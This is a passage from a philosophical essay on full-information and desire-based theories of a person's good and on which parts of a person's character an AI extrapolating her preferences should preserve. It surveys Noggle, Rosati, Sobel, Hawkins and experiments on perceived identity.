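Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, shows how small corrections lead to such demands. He begins with the simplest theory, on which a person is better off whenever she gets something she desires. If someone wants a wrench only because he wrongly believes it will do the job, getting it doesn't help him, so the theory has to disregard desires that rest on false beliefs.

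Cathy doesn't want a cat, but only because she wrongly believes she is allergic to cats. She has no mistaken desire for the theory to disregard, so to explain why a cat would be good for her, it has to count a desire she would have without the false belief. Dave, an unhappy loner, has no false belief about cats, but it has never occurred to him that one would be good company. If the theory corrects for Cathy's error, it seems it should also correct for Dave's ignorance, and it then counts whatever a person would want with full information.

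Information alone may not change what a person wants. A man might believe his friends when they rightly tell him that opera would enrich his life, and still have no wish to go until he has heard some. Other tastes require training as well as experience. A person's character can also keep him from appreciating some things. Noggle's examples are someone too shy to enjoy being a singer or a stand-up comedian, and someone too impatient to appreciate being a parent. If they overcame these traits, they might find the same roles immensely rewarding.

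Each step is taken for the same reason, which is that the person fails to want something that would make her life better. But the steps change different things about her. In the notation used above for Mara's choice, Cathy and Dave need a change in their information $I$, while the shy singer needs a change in his preferences $u_\theta$, and perhaps in what he is able to do. The opera-goer could fit either case, because a first evening at the opera might reveal a taste he already had or give him a new one.

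Noggle thinks that counting only the desires people actually have, along with anything that satisfies them, would hide the slide without stopping it. Dave does want companionship, which a cat would provide, but wanting companionship is not the same as wanting a cat, just as someone who wants to see Venus may complain about being woken to see the morning star. And if skiing counts as good for Jane because she wants fun and would find skiing fun once she tried it, then opera plus a musical education counts as satisfying a desire for good music. Even a man with modest political ambitions could fulfil them by becoming a racist and rising through the Ku Klux Klan. To exclude that result, the theory would have to count only changes that improve him, which would require a standard for improvement.

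Beliefs can be judged by a neutral standard, truth, but Noggle finds no comparable standard for traits. If he became more spiritual, he might want a life of asceticism and meditation, and if he became more worldly, he might want to leave philosophy for a business degree. Calling either temperament correct presupposes a view about which life would be better for him, which is what the theory was supposed to supply.

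The remaining way to be neutral is to use an *ideal observer*, who would consider every option from the viewpoint of every personality, education and ideology the person could acquire. Noggle suggests that the observer's strongest preferences would then be the ideal ones. But the strength of a preference partly reflects temperament, so ranking by strength would again favor one kind of character. A zealot who wants one thing fiercely would tend to prevail over a mild man who wants several things moderately.

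Noggle quotes the philosopher Mark Johnston, who says that a person could hear how her evaluations differ from the ideal observer's and coherently answer, "So what?" Calling the observer a metaphor for a collection of corrected preferences doesn't help, since those preferences still come from imaginary people quite unlike her. Noggle argues that philosophers have treated desires too much like beliefs. Someone seeking the truth can discard everything particular to her own point of view because the truth is the same for everyone, but what makes her well off may not do the same for anyone else. His solution allows only corrections that leave a person's central concerns in place.

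One could also ask why a theory based on desire should correct desires at all. In a comment on Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a post about these theories, a reader quotes an argument by the philosopher David Enoch. People keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, a weak battery would be no reason to distrust it. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, it is unclear why she should improve them first. Taken strictly, this argument would leave Cathy without her cat. But Cathy has her own reason to want that correction, since she presumably wants a true belief about the allergy. The shy man may have no such reason to want his shyness removed.

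### Why the adviser's wishes should bind her

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, makes two arguments against what she calls the *Ideal Advisor*. The first starts from the premise that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, which full-information theorists tend to accept. Rosati adds that nobody can fully understand certain options without emotional capacities that the person may lack. In a review of Rosati's paper, Norlin (1995) describes a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. To understand how this makes them feel, her adviser has to empathise with them. But an adviser with that much empathy may care about different things than she does, and then she has no evident reason to be moved by its wishes. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary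 chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to.

Railton could reply that the adviser only says what it would want if it were in the blunt woman's place and as blunt as she is. This helps if she values her friendships and doesn't see that she is losing them, because the adviser can appeal to something she cares about. But if she doesn't care about her friends' discomfort and would lose nothing by it, the recommendation to keep quiet comes only from the adviser's empathy.

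*An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) makes a similar point with the example of David, who is miserable abroad and about to turn on the radio, which has only boring news. He doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. If he already loves music, the advice to go matters to him, but it does so because of his present state of mind, and Railton wanted facts about value to be independent of such states. If he would love music only once he was fully informed, the actual David may feel nothing at the festival. Zhuang mainly objects to Railton's attempt to derive value from natural facts. For the question of character, only the second case is a problem, since a theory that aims to stay true to David can depend on what he is like.

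Another reply is to limit the information the person receives. Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments apply to knowing everything about one's options, and that Rosati might accept a theory on which the person knows all she is capable of knowing. Rosati describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. The blunt woman can learn under such conditions that two friends have stopped calling, and she doesn't need a new capacity for empathy to understand it. One could also restrict the information to what is relevant to the person's existing concerns. Dave would then learn about cats, because he wants company. But a person with no interest in music might never learn anything that led her to opera, even if she would have come to love it.

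Beaulieu's master's thesis at the University of Manitoba, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the full-information theory more directly. Rosati had objected that the theory identifies a person with her current motivations and so can't properly address what kind of person to be, since her ideals may conflict with those motivations. Beaulieu answers that personal ideals are themselves part of her motivations. If the blunt woman wishes she were kinder, the empathetic adviser reflects a motivation she already has. This reply is convincing for people who have such ideals, but it doesn't apply to someone who is content to be blunt. Beaulieu also argues that the changes full information would make to a person's motivations are beneficial. Judging that requires a standard of benefit that doesn't already assume the changed person's point of view, which raises the difficulty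 about the right traits again.

### Whether one mind can know many lives

Rosati's second argument is that an Ideal Advisor may be impossible. A person can choose between liquorice and peach ice cream without needing different tastes for each flavour, but someone deciding whether to become more responsive to other people's feelings or remain unresponsive is choosing which sensibilities to have. Most people can fully appreciate either life only if their character already suits it. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no independent personality with which to prefer one. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that imagining such an adviser leads to vexing problems, not that the adviser is impossible.

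Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, comes to a similar conclusion by asking how the adviser would acquire its knowledge. His argument runs as follows:

1. To say which life is best for a person, the adviser has to evaluate very different lives that she could lead.
2. Some lives can be evaluated only by experiencing them.
3. Experiencing one life can make someone incapable of experiencing another without bias.
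4. So the most plausible adviser lives each life in turn, forgets it before the next, and recovers all the memories at the end.
5. Suddenly remembering a life, with a mind shaped by many others, may be very different from living it.
6. So the adviser may be unable to judge the lives it remembers, and the whole process might even drive it insane.

It is risky to solve this problem by stipulating that the adviser is saner. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* raises the possibility that anyone similar enough to the original person to serve as a standard for her good would go mad, in which case no suitable adviser exists. A mind that could live as both a hermit and a banker, and remember both lives calmly, is probably not much like the hermit, the banker, or the original person.

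The second premise is open to doubt, because living a life sometimes makes someone a worse judge of it. Commenting on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky notes that he would think heroin an excellent idea if he became addicted to it, and that this is no reason to give him any. He would rather model how a person would judge future experiences by her current values, including how much she values the satisfaction of desires she doesn't yet have. This would keep the judge's character close to the present self's. He admits that it shifts much of the difficulty to specifying a kind of care for one's future selves that doesn't simply adopt whatever those selves want.

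Gwern instead questions the first premise's demand that the adviser never be wrong. Sobel was attacking theories that define a person's good, and a definition has to give plausible answers in every case. But an AI that uses the adviser to estimate a person's good can tolerate some error, as people do when they compare careers they have never had. Murphy likewise suggests that a theory with a less demanding information requirement might escape both Sobel's and Rosati's objections. The AI's estimate would presumably be worst for the lives most different from the person's own, which are also the lives that would require her to change most.

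Sobel also worries that an adviser used to perfection might judge its ordinary counterpart better off dead. The adviser might see her life as a loss compared with its own, much as people might see their own lives after a severe brain injury. Yudkowsky attributes this problem to loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, typically by a factor of about 2 to 2.5. An adviser that evaluated outcomes directly, instead of comparing them with its own position, wouldn't have this bias. Another commenter answered that the adviser should recommend raising the person to its own level rather than letting her die. But that change might leave little of her character.

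### The same facts, presented differently

Velleman argues, against Brandt, that the same facts can move a person differently depending on how they are presented. If he is right, there is no single answer to what she would want if she knew the facts, even if she never acquires a new emotion or lives another life.

Mara's case shows how easily this can happen. The Mara who only mildly dislikes being watched takes the job once she knows that a beginner's real chance of freezing is 10%, because the job is then worth 4 to her. She might instead learn the same figure from a film of one beginner standing silent in the booth while the delegates turn to look. If the film makes her rate the badness of freezing at 70 instead of 20, the job's value falls by 5, to −1, and she refuses it, even though she still believes the chance of freezing is 10%.

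Brandt's therapy calls for presenting information vividly and repeatedly, but a film of a triumphant beginner could be just as vivid as a frightening one. Showing a cautious woman both films, or giving her only the number, might seem fairer. However, a tendency to dwell on the worst picture is part of some people's character. An AI that balanced every frightening image with a cheering one might be correcting a distortion, or it might be replacing her way of thinking with that of a more even-tempered woman.

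Limiting the information to what is relevant leaves fewer facts to present, but the AI still has to choose how to present them. The advice structure doesn't remove that choice, since the adviser also learned the facts in some form. The most promising answer may be to try several fair presentations and see whether the preference persists. If Mara takes the job after a table of figures, a conversation with a nervous colleague and both films, the AI has reasonably good evidence of what she wants. If her answer keeps changing, the facts alone don't determine her choice.

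### Which informed self counts

If a person can become informed in several ways, she has several possible informed selves. Sobel points out that a woman's outlook changes over the years, so her idealised self at thirty may disagree with her idealised self at sixty, a problem he calls "too many voices". Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, asks more generally which informed self has authority. He attributes the appeal of these theories to two intuitions about value, one about motivation and one about knowledge, and argues that no single theory can satisfy both. In the cases above, a more knowledgeable self is better placed to judge what is good for the person, but a self who is still much like her is more likely to choose a good that can move her.

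Limiting information doesn't avoid the conflict. Loeb argues that restricting it to the science of the person's day would make what is good for her depend implausibly on when she lives. If Lonnie had travelled before anyone understood dehydration, the restricted theory might have endorsed his glass of milk, even though it would still have upset his stomach.

Railton is willing to accept some plurality. If A+, imagining himself in A's place, finds several sets of wants equally appealing, then several options are equally good for A. He also hopes that changing beliefs in small steps will lead to a definite A+, provided that the order of the steps doesn't matter in the end, a condition he calls "a big 'if'". Plurality is harmless in small matters, such as what to have for dinner. But if one informed self would have Noggle become a monk and another a businessman, saying that both lives are equally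 good gives an AI no reason to choose either, though it may have to act.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests a parliament. The AI would model many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and let some of them vote and trade. No member has to live several lives and forget them, which avoids the amnesia problem but also means that no member can compare all the lives. The result depends heavily on which members are chosen. Suppose that 60 of 100 extrapolated Maras grew up through years of conference work and 40 through years of translating at home, and that each votes for the life she knows. Conference work wins the vote, but it would lose if the numbers were reversed. The post warns that choosing members at random could produce a vote by the mad. A commenter adds that members might argue for whatever life would make the person most like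 them.

An AI could instead pick the informed self closest to the present one, perhaps using one of the measures of personality described earlier. That would explicitly favour her character. But two informed selves could be equally close, and which selves counted as close would depend on the measure.

### What remains under each test

The likeness test requires the extrapolated self to keep the person's personality, and Sobel's argument implies that this limits what that self can know. A mind that had been through the hermit's life and the banker's would almost certainly fail the test, so full information and likeness are probably incompatible wherever understanding a life requires having lived it. More modest information avoids this problem. Whether Rosati's first argument holds depends on the definition of personality. If likeness means similar Big Five scores, the extrapolated self can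 pass and still care about things the present self doesn't. If likeness includes what the person values most, the two selves can differ much less in what they care about. Velleman's objection holds under most definitions, because the Mara who saw the frightening film and the Mara who saw the bare figure could have nearly the same personality and give opposite answers. Loeb's objection also holds, except where one informed self is clearly the closest.

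The acceptance test, on which the present self has to agree after an explanation, answers Rosati's objection best. The recommendation gets its authority from the woman's own agreement, and a blunt woman who remains unmoved can refuse. The test also doesn't depend on a mind that has lived many lives, although Mara may have to take on trust whatever only experience could teach her. But Velleman's objection becomes more serious, because the AI chooses how to present each explanation. An AI that could predict Mara's response to each film could get whichever answer it chose without telling her anything false. Loeb's objection applies in a similar way, because Mara might agree with whichever informed self the AI explained first. Hearing from several informed selves before she answers would help with both problems, but the longer explanation might itself change her.

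Rosati's objection is weaker under the advice test, which asks what the extrapolated self would want for the present self as she is, but it still applies. An adviser can make allowance for Mara's timidity, but she still needs a reason to care what it thinks. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the adviser can't want her to want something that it would be irrational for her to want, and that whether it would be irrational depends on how she could rationally come to want it. So what the adviser could reliably convey to her limits what it could reasonably recommend. This limit brings the advice test closer to the acceptance test, and it excludes the most alien recommendations along with some good ones that are hard to explain.

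Velleman's and Loeb's objections also apply to advisers, but advisers who want different lives for themselves can still agree about someone else's next step. The bold Mara and an equally informed Mara who had stayed at home might both recommend the one-day trial, because she would lose little and could go back to her translations on Tuesday. Sobel's problem is also smaller here, since neither adviser has to compare whole lives to recommend a single day. Noggle's impatient man, wondering whether to become a parent, has no such trial. The version of him who became patient and the version who never needed to may give him opposite advice, and following either would make him more like the version who gave it.

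## Which parts of a person must stay the same

The impatient man's two advisers disagree, and more advice won't settle which of them to follow. Noggle would look at the man himself instead. In his view, an adviser's wishes stop being relevant to a person's good once the adviser has lost the concerns that make that person who he is. So we have to know which concerns those are before correcting any desire.

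### Integrity and the web of self

For Noggle, a change must preserve a person's *integrity*. An imagined change does this if and only if it preserves the concerns, attitudes and other mental states that constitute her self. He can imagine events that would turn him into a Jesuit monk, and others that would turn him into a neo-Nazi. He would still be the same human being in either case. But if he learned that he was going to become the neo-Nazi, he would feel disgust at his future self, who would reject the things he now lives for.

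The monk is a more useful case than the neo-Nazi, because we can find fault with a neo-Nazi without a theory of the self. Even if the monk is wise, kind and grateful for his conversion, his wishes don't determine what is good for Noggle the philosopher, who could come to have them only by giving up what his life is now about. In general, a wish counts towards a person's good only if she could have it without changing her deepest concerns.

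Noggle explains which concerns are deepest by extending the philosopher W. V. Quine's image of a person's beliefs as a web. Beliefs near the centre include 2 + 2 = 4 and the religious or political convictions that someone uses to interpret whatever else she learns. Desires form a similar web, with a few very general ones at the centre. Some of these, such as the desires for food, love and self-esteem, are probably inborn. Others, such as the desires to be loyal, raise a family or fight oppression, vary from person to person. The central desires combine with beliefs about how to achieve things to produce the many particular desires further out. Whims and passing moods are at the edge, where they come and go without affecting the centre.

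For Noggle, a central concern is one that a person holds as an end in itself and has built much of her other motivation around. She can't imagine losing it without imagining becoming someone else. It also gives her standards for deciding which of her other desires to keep. Many philosophers would instead define who a person is by her *higher-order desires*, which are desires about her own desires. Noggle thinks that these usually reflect her central concerns, and that when they don't, the central concerns determine who she is.

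An AI could most easily check how much a person has built around a concern, by deleting the concern from its model of her and seeing what else changes. Without her love of languages, Mara's job, her reading and half her friendships would lose their point, but losing her false belief about beginners would only change her mind about one job. However, her timidity might support as much as her love of languages does. It could explain why she works at home, stays in a small town and telephones her sister on evenings when other people go out. That would make it central by this measure, though she has never thought of it as something to live for. Noggle describes several marks of a central concern but doesn't say which should take priority when they conflict.

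Noggle's rule answers Enoch's question of why a theory based on desire should correct desires at all. Correcting a person's less central desires brings them into line with the central ones. Dave the loner, for example, wants company, and wanting a cat would serve that central desire better than his present wishes do. Keeping the central desires fixed also makes it possible to say what the corrected person would want. Noggle compares guessing what he would want as a monk to guessing what he would want after a lobotomy, where the answer depends on which parts of him are left.

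### Asking what sort of person to be

People sometimes wonder whether to become someone quite different, and Noggle's theory has to leave room for this. He compares the choice to choosing a game. A chess player gains nothing by hearing which move would be good in draughts, but she can sensibly ask whether to play draughts instead. Likewise, a person can ask what would make her life go well, given who she is, or she can ask what kind of life to lead. To answer the second question, she will typically appeal to moral ideals or to an ideal of an admirable life. She might become an underpaid social worker instead of a rich drug dealer without thinking she will be better off.

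Noggle concedes that no sharp line separates the centre from the edge, and that a person probably has more than one centre. Integrity therefore comes in degrees, and questions about what is good for someone gradually become questions about what sort of person to be.

Rosati put a difficult case to Noggle. A man Noggle calls Randy has organised his life around Ayn Rand's philosophy of selfishness. Other people find him rude and dogmatic, and he is lonely. If his creed is central, a theory that protects central concerns seems to protect what isolates him. Noggle answers that Randy also values friendship, perhaps more deeply than he has realised, so two of his central concerns conflict. He can decide which to give up by considering everything else he cares about.

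Applied to extrapolation, this answer would let an AI remove a central concern when the person's other central concerns give a reason to remove it. Noggle's rule protects the centre as a whole, and individual concerns only as part of it. But if Randy didn't miss having friends, nothing in him would give a reason for the correction. Noggle accepts results like this, and thinks that even evil people might flourish by satisfying evil desires.

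### What people think makes someone a different person

On Noggle's account, people can have very different central concerns. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five online experiments with American participants on whether some parts of the mind matter more than others to people's judgements of identity in general.

In one experiment, people read about Jim, an accountant who receives new brain tissue after a car accident. Depending on the version, he then thinks and acts as before, or he has lost his ability to recognise objects, his memories, all his desires or his moral conscience. Participants rated how far they agreed that he was still Jim. In a second experiment, participants rated how much a pill that removed a single trait would change a person. In a third, they judged which of a man's traits would follow his soul into a new body. In a fourth, they imagined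 meeting a friend after 40 years and rated how much each of 56 changes would alter the friend's true self. Higher numbers in the table mean that people treated a category as more important to who someone is.

| Imagined event | Participants | Moral traits | Other personality traits | Memories | Desires | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain transplant (scale of 1–7) | 148 | 4.8 | not tested | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
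| Pill that removes a trait (0–100%) | 209 | 60.7 | 51.8 | 39.2 | 40.4 | 37.7 |
| Soul enters a new body (1–7) | 318 | 4.7 | not tested | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Friend after 40 years (0–100%) | 79 | 62.3 | 45.3 | 36.1 | 31.1 | 29.7 |

In the remaining experiment, 118 people saw pairs of traits and chose which was more likely to survive reincarnation. They chose honesty in 89% of its pairings and creativity, the most popular non-moral trait, in 47%.

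Moral traits ranked first every time, though not always by much. When Jim lost his conscience, the average rating was 4.8 on a scale where 4 is neutral, so people were on average only slightly inclined to deny that he was still Jim. The difference between losing a conscience and losing memories or desires accounts for about 4.5% of the variance in their answers. The gap between moral traits and other personality traits is clearer. The average gap divided by its standard deviation across participants is about 0.6 for the pills and 1.0 for the old friend, conventionally a medium and a large effect.

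Individual traits also fit Noggle's account imperfectly. Participants thought that removing "being a jerk" would change someone by 64%, but that removing the wish to be a doctor would change them by only 36%. Yet a vocation is the sort of project that Noggle puts at the centre of a person, and being a jerk rarely is. This doesn't refute him, because participants didn't know how far the would-be doctor had built a life around medicine. Removing shyness scored 57%, about the same as removing virtuousness, so these participants would probably have considered the bold Mara a substantially different woman, even though her morals hadn't changed.

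These ratings are one way to choose the weights in the formula for distance between trait profiles. If a rating is proportional to how far a change of standard size moves someone, a moral trait should have (60.7/51.8)², or about 1.4, times the weight of another trait based on the pill experiment, and (62.3/45.3)², or about 1.9, times the weight based on the old friend experiment. Both are well below the weight of 3 considered earlier for agreeableness.

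### Relatives of people with dementia

People may react differently to imaginary pills than to someone they live with. *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2015) therefore surveyed 248 relatives and friends of patients, recruited through online support groups. About three-quarters described a spouse or partner. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which can make people dishonest, tactless or indifferent to others' feelings. Another 114 had Alzheimer's disease, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement.

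Participants rated the patient's symptoms and how much the patient had changed in 15 moral traits and 15 other traits, such as creativity and sociability. They also answered four questions about identity, including whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger. Their average ratings of whether the patient was still the same person underneath, on a scale of 1 to 5, were 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. Across all four questions, frontotemporal dementia disrupted perceived identity by 0.45 standard deviations more than Alzheimer's and 1.54 more than ALS. Severity can't easily explain these differences, since participants considered patients with all three diseases about equally impaired in daily life.

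Strohminger and Nichols then used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each kind of change was associated with a perceived loss of identity, holding the others constant. Moral change had a standardised coefficient of 0.73, and difficulty with language had one of 0.15. The coefficients for memory loss and change in the other traits were almost exactly zero. The more a patient's identity seemed to have changed, the more the relationship had deteriorated.

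"Neurodegeneration and Identity" concludes that memory loss has no measurable effect on perceived identity, but its results for Alzheimer's patients alone are less clear. In that group, the coefficient for memory loss was 0.28, about half the coefficient for moral change, with a p-value of 0.097. In a sample of 114, a real effect of that size could easily miss the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

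The result for non-moral traits is also hard to interpret, because these traits consistently came second to moral ones when people considered imaginary pills or old friends. If a patient's honesty and curiosity fade together, a model of this kind may attribute most of the resulting loss of identity to honesty. The same person also supplied both sets of ratings, so a woman who feels that she has lost her husband might describe him as less loyal because of that feeling. And all the patients were ill, whereas extrapolation is supposed to improve a person's judgement.

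### Whose values define the true self

An extrapolated self who is "more the person she wished to be" will often be a morally better person. In the experiment with the old friend, participants judged that moral improvement altered his true self nearly as much as moral decline did. The seven changes for the worse, such as becoming cruel, averaged about 65%, and the seven for the better, such as becoming more forgiving, averaged about 60%. According to *Investigating the Moral Self*, a summary of a research project, moral change in either direction disrupts perceived identity more than memory loss does.

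Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), in *Value Judgments and the True Self*, found that participants were more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they considered good than in behaviour they considered bad. When people think about someone close to them who has changed, they likewise tend to see improvements as movement towards the true self and declines as movement away from it. This is compatible with the previous finding, although the two seem to conflict. The Scrooge who wakes up generous on Christmas morning is very unlike the old miser, yet many readers feel that he has found his true nature.

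People disagree about what is good, which makes it hard for an AI to decide whether an extrapolation is faithful. Newman and colleagues found that observers' own moral values influence what they take to be someone else's true self. If a man feels attracted to other men but believes that homosexuality is wrong, liberals are more likely to see his true self in the attraction and conservatives in the belief. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) connects the same tendency with judgements about what a person values and whether she is happy. So if an AI learned from human raters which values are central to a stranger, it would partly be learning the raters' morality. The raters' characters could matter too. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that people who score high on a measure of psychopathy have a weaker preference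 for moral information, or none.

The belief in a good true self may be widespread. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman (2017) write in a review that it is stable across cultures and that people hold it about themselves as well as others. Lee and Feldman designed a preregistered replication of Newman, Bloom and Knobe's studies that adds a measure of social norms. The measure is useful because a participant's own values usually match those of her society, and either could be influencing her answers.

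Even universal agreement about the true self wouldn't show that people have one, or that it is good. Strohminger and Nichols say their 2014 experiments aimed to find out what people believe. They suggest that moral character dominates these beliefs because people keep track of one another partly to find reliable partners for cooperation. That would explain why others care so much about a person's honesty, but it wouldn't show that honesty matters most to her. They also suspect that memories and preferences may matter more to how people see themselves than to how others see them.

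The evidence therefore supports different conclusions depending on what an AI is trying to preserve. The judgement of Mara's sister nearly defines success if the aim is for her to recognise the extrapolated Mara, but if the aim is to keep what Mara lives for, it is useful only so far as the sister knows what that is. Such judgements don't settle numerical identity in either case. Someone who denies that the transplant patient is "still Jim" may not mean that he is literally a different person, since they would presumably still expect Jim's wife to visit him in hospital.

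### Sharon and the magnificent alteration

The experiments and Noggle's theory both concern how much of a person survives a change. In *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, Hawkins (2019) doubts that how much survives explains whether the change is good for the person. She calls a change *radical* if it alters several of a person's core values or something deeper in their psychology, such as one of the Big Five traits.

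Hawkins's main example is Sharon, a talented painter with recurrent severe depression. The episodes stop her from painting and damage her relationships. She has come to believe that she has to suffer them to be creative. She is even somewhat proud of her depression, and she thinks other people's lives lack depth. A medication would end the episodes, but it would subtly alter her personality, and she would give up her career as a painter. She would find other work just as fulfilling, form lasting relationships and look back on the medication as an excellent choice. Sharon doesn't currently want any of this. Hawkins thinks the change would still be good for her, and suspects that most readers will agree.

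She explains this with her *future-based reasons* view. A person has most reason, as far as her own interests go, to choose the future that contains the most welfare for her. What is good for her in that future depends on what she and the world are like then, not on what she wants now or would want for herself if fully informed. This view rules out desire-based theories such as Railton's and Noggle's, and it means Sharon should take the medication.

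Hawkins then gives a case that challenges her own view. Chloe's life is going fairly well, though her values and personality sometimes keep her from achieving her goals. A scientist offers her what he calls the magnificent alteration. It would erase her memories, beliefs and values, and adjust her extraversion, conscientiousness and other personality traits to the levels that most often lead to happiness. If future welfare is all that matters, and the alteration would greatly increase it, Chloe should accept. Hawkins shares the common intuition that she shouldn't.

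An obvious explanation is that the woman who woke up wouldn't be Chloe. As a claim about numerical identity, this works only if a human being stops existing when she loses her psychology. Hawkins rejects that view using a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which captors tell you that they will erase your mind, fill it with false memories and then torture the person who results. It still makes sense to fear the torture, which suggests to Hawkins that you would be the one to feel it. If so, Chloe would also survive her alteration. Williams drew a more cautious conclusion from the case, and philosophers still disagree about it.

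The explanation could instead be about character. Chloe would certainly have a new character, but Sharon might too. If core values define the self, a medicated Sharon who cares little about most of what used to matter to her may count as a new self. Theories of this kind don't specify how much change is too much. If a life story defines the self, Sharon needs a single coherent story that covers her life before and after medication. To tell it, she might have to admit that she was never as deep, nor other people as shallow, as she had thought. Hawkins argues that nobody should use either theory to explain Chloe's case until it is clear that the theory gives the right answer about Sharon's. She doesn't claim to show that either one gives the wrong answer.

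Hawkins also asks why staying the same should be good for anyone. Radical changes are risky and often turn out badly, but that doesn't explain Chloe's case, which stipulates a good result. People who value something tend to think it would be a mistake not to value it. This explains why they resist change, but doesn't justify their resistance. One could declare that losing one's self is a basic harm, which grows with the size of the change. Hawkins accepts that this would give the right answer, but finds it mysterious why it should be true.

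Hawkins herself suggests counting *transition costs*. Someone who has changed radically may need new friends, projects and a career, which take years to build. Suppose Chloe's present life is worth 5 units of welfare a year, and the alteration would give her five years at −2 followed by 7 a year for the rest of her life. If she has 20 years left, she gets −10 + 105 = 95 units by accepting and 100 by refusing. If she has 40 years left, she gets 235 by accepting and 200 by refusing. Hawkins agrees that starting over might be worth it for someone very young or with little to lose.

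But the intuition about Chloe doesn't seem to depend on her age. If the scientist also arranged a job that suited the new woman and friends who took to her at once, most of the costs would disappear, but the offer would hardly be more appealing. Transition costs therefore explain part of what is wrong with radical change, but probably not what most people find appalling in this case. Hawkins acknowledges that she hasn't solved the problem entirely. She still gives identity a secondary role, because "Some of my prudential goods require that I be me."

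### A reply on Noggle's behalf

Noggle wrote twenty years before Hawkins, but the best reply can probably be built from his paper. He uses integrity to mark the point where a person's own concerns can no longer decide whether a change is good for her, and she has to ask what sort of person to be. He never proposed it as a way to sort radical changes into good and bad ones. He could agree that the medicated life would be the better one to lead, but deny that this makes it good for the painter as she is.

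Noggle also doesn't need to declare the loss of self a basic and mysterious harm. If a person's good consists in satisfying her central concerns and the desires that depend on them, every central concern she loses leaves fewer ways to benefit her by her present standards. Chloe's alteration would remove all her central concerns. Sharon would keep her memories and her appreciation of art, and she may always have wanted lasting love, as Randy wanted friends. If so, many of her central concerns could give her reason to approve of the medication, and Noggle's theory does distinguish her case from Chloe's.

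Hawkins could respond by stipulating that Sharon doesn't have this wish, or that it matters much less to her than being an artist. Noggle would then have to say that the medication isn't good for her, even though she would be happier with it and glad to have taken it. That is hard to accept. However, Sharon's later gratitude is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who can change a person deeply enough can also change what she will think of the change, just as the scientist could make the new Chloe grateful.

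Whoever is right about what is good for Sharon, an AI that extrapolates her preferences needs a reason to think she would want the medication. Hawkins's argument doesn't give one, because it deliberately sets aside what Sharon wants. A doctor might recommend the drug because it would improve her life, but an AI that acts on her extrapolated wishes would have to find something in her present concerns that supports taking it, such as a wish for a lasting relationship. If it told her what it expects to happen, including that she would stop painting, she might well refuse the drug.

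## Wishing to be a different sort of person

Sharon is attached to the temperament that a medication would alter, but other people would gladly lose part of theirs. If Mara has wished for years that she were less timid, an AI that protects her timidity preserves a trait she would like to lose. The likeness test does not account for such a wish. Keeping a person's character fixed can therefore also be unfaithful to her.

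### What people try to change, and how far they get

Some people act on the wish by using PEACH, a smartphone app in which a chatbot coaches users who want to raise or lower one of their Big Five traits. Stieger, Nißen and colleagues (2018), in *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change*, planned a randomised trial in which a comparison group had to wait for the coaching. *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?* reports the outcome for 1,523 adults. The most popular goals were to have fewer negative emotions (26.7%), to be more conscientious (26.1%) and to be more extraverted (24.6%). These adults had volunteered for coaching, so the percentages show which changes such volunteers want but don't measure how common the wish is in general.

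The chatbot talked with participants twice a day for three months, giving them information, small tasks and feedback. Coached participants reported more change in their chosen trait than the comparison group did. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, a further analysis of the same data, calls the trial the strongest evidence to date that an intervention can change broad traits in people who aren't patients. It adds that nobody yet knew whether the narrower traits within each broad one change in the same way. So a woman who wants the nerve to speak up in meetings might choose "more extraverted" as her goal and come to enjoy parties more without becoming more assertive.

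A smaller and newer trial, *Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention*, began with 38 people with multiple sclerosis and 22 healthy ageing adults. Some received an app and remote coaching sessions, in which they identified their values, set goals and tracked their progress, while the others waited. After 12 weeks, 44 of the 60 remained. Conscientiousness rose in the coached group, with an effect size of 0.93, and didn't change in the waiting group. That is more than a trait typically changed over 12 years in the study by Atherton and colleagues, but it probably overstates the change, because the group was small, a quarter of the participants had left, and people who have worked hard at being organised have a motive to describe themselves that way.

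The coaching had no detectable effect on neuroticism, depression or anxiety. So people may be able to change one trait they dislike while keeping much of the rest, although the trial was so small that it could easily have missed modest side effects. An AI that modelled Mara as somewhat bolder might be describing someone she could become within a year by her own efforts, but neither trial supports modelling her as not timid at all.

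### Wanting to want

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) gives the standard account of such wishes. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something or not to do it. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what craving felt like. He wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it, so he might sensibly put it out of reach before he starts to crave it.

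When people want to have a certain desire, they usually want it to move them to act, which Frankfurt calls a *second-order volition*. He illustrates this with two addicts who both always give in to their craving. One hates his addiction and struggles against it. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants to act on the second desire. By siding with the desire to abstain, he makes it more truly his own, and he can say that the craving moves him against his will. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, may have the same two desires but doesn't care which one he acts on.

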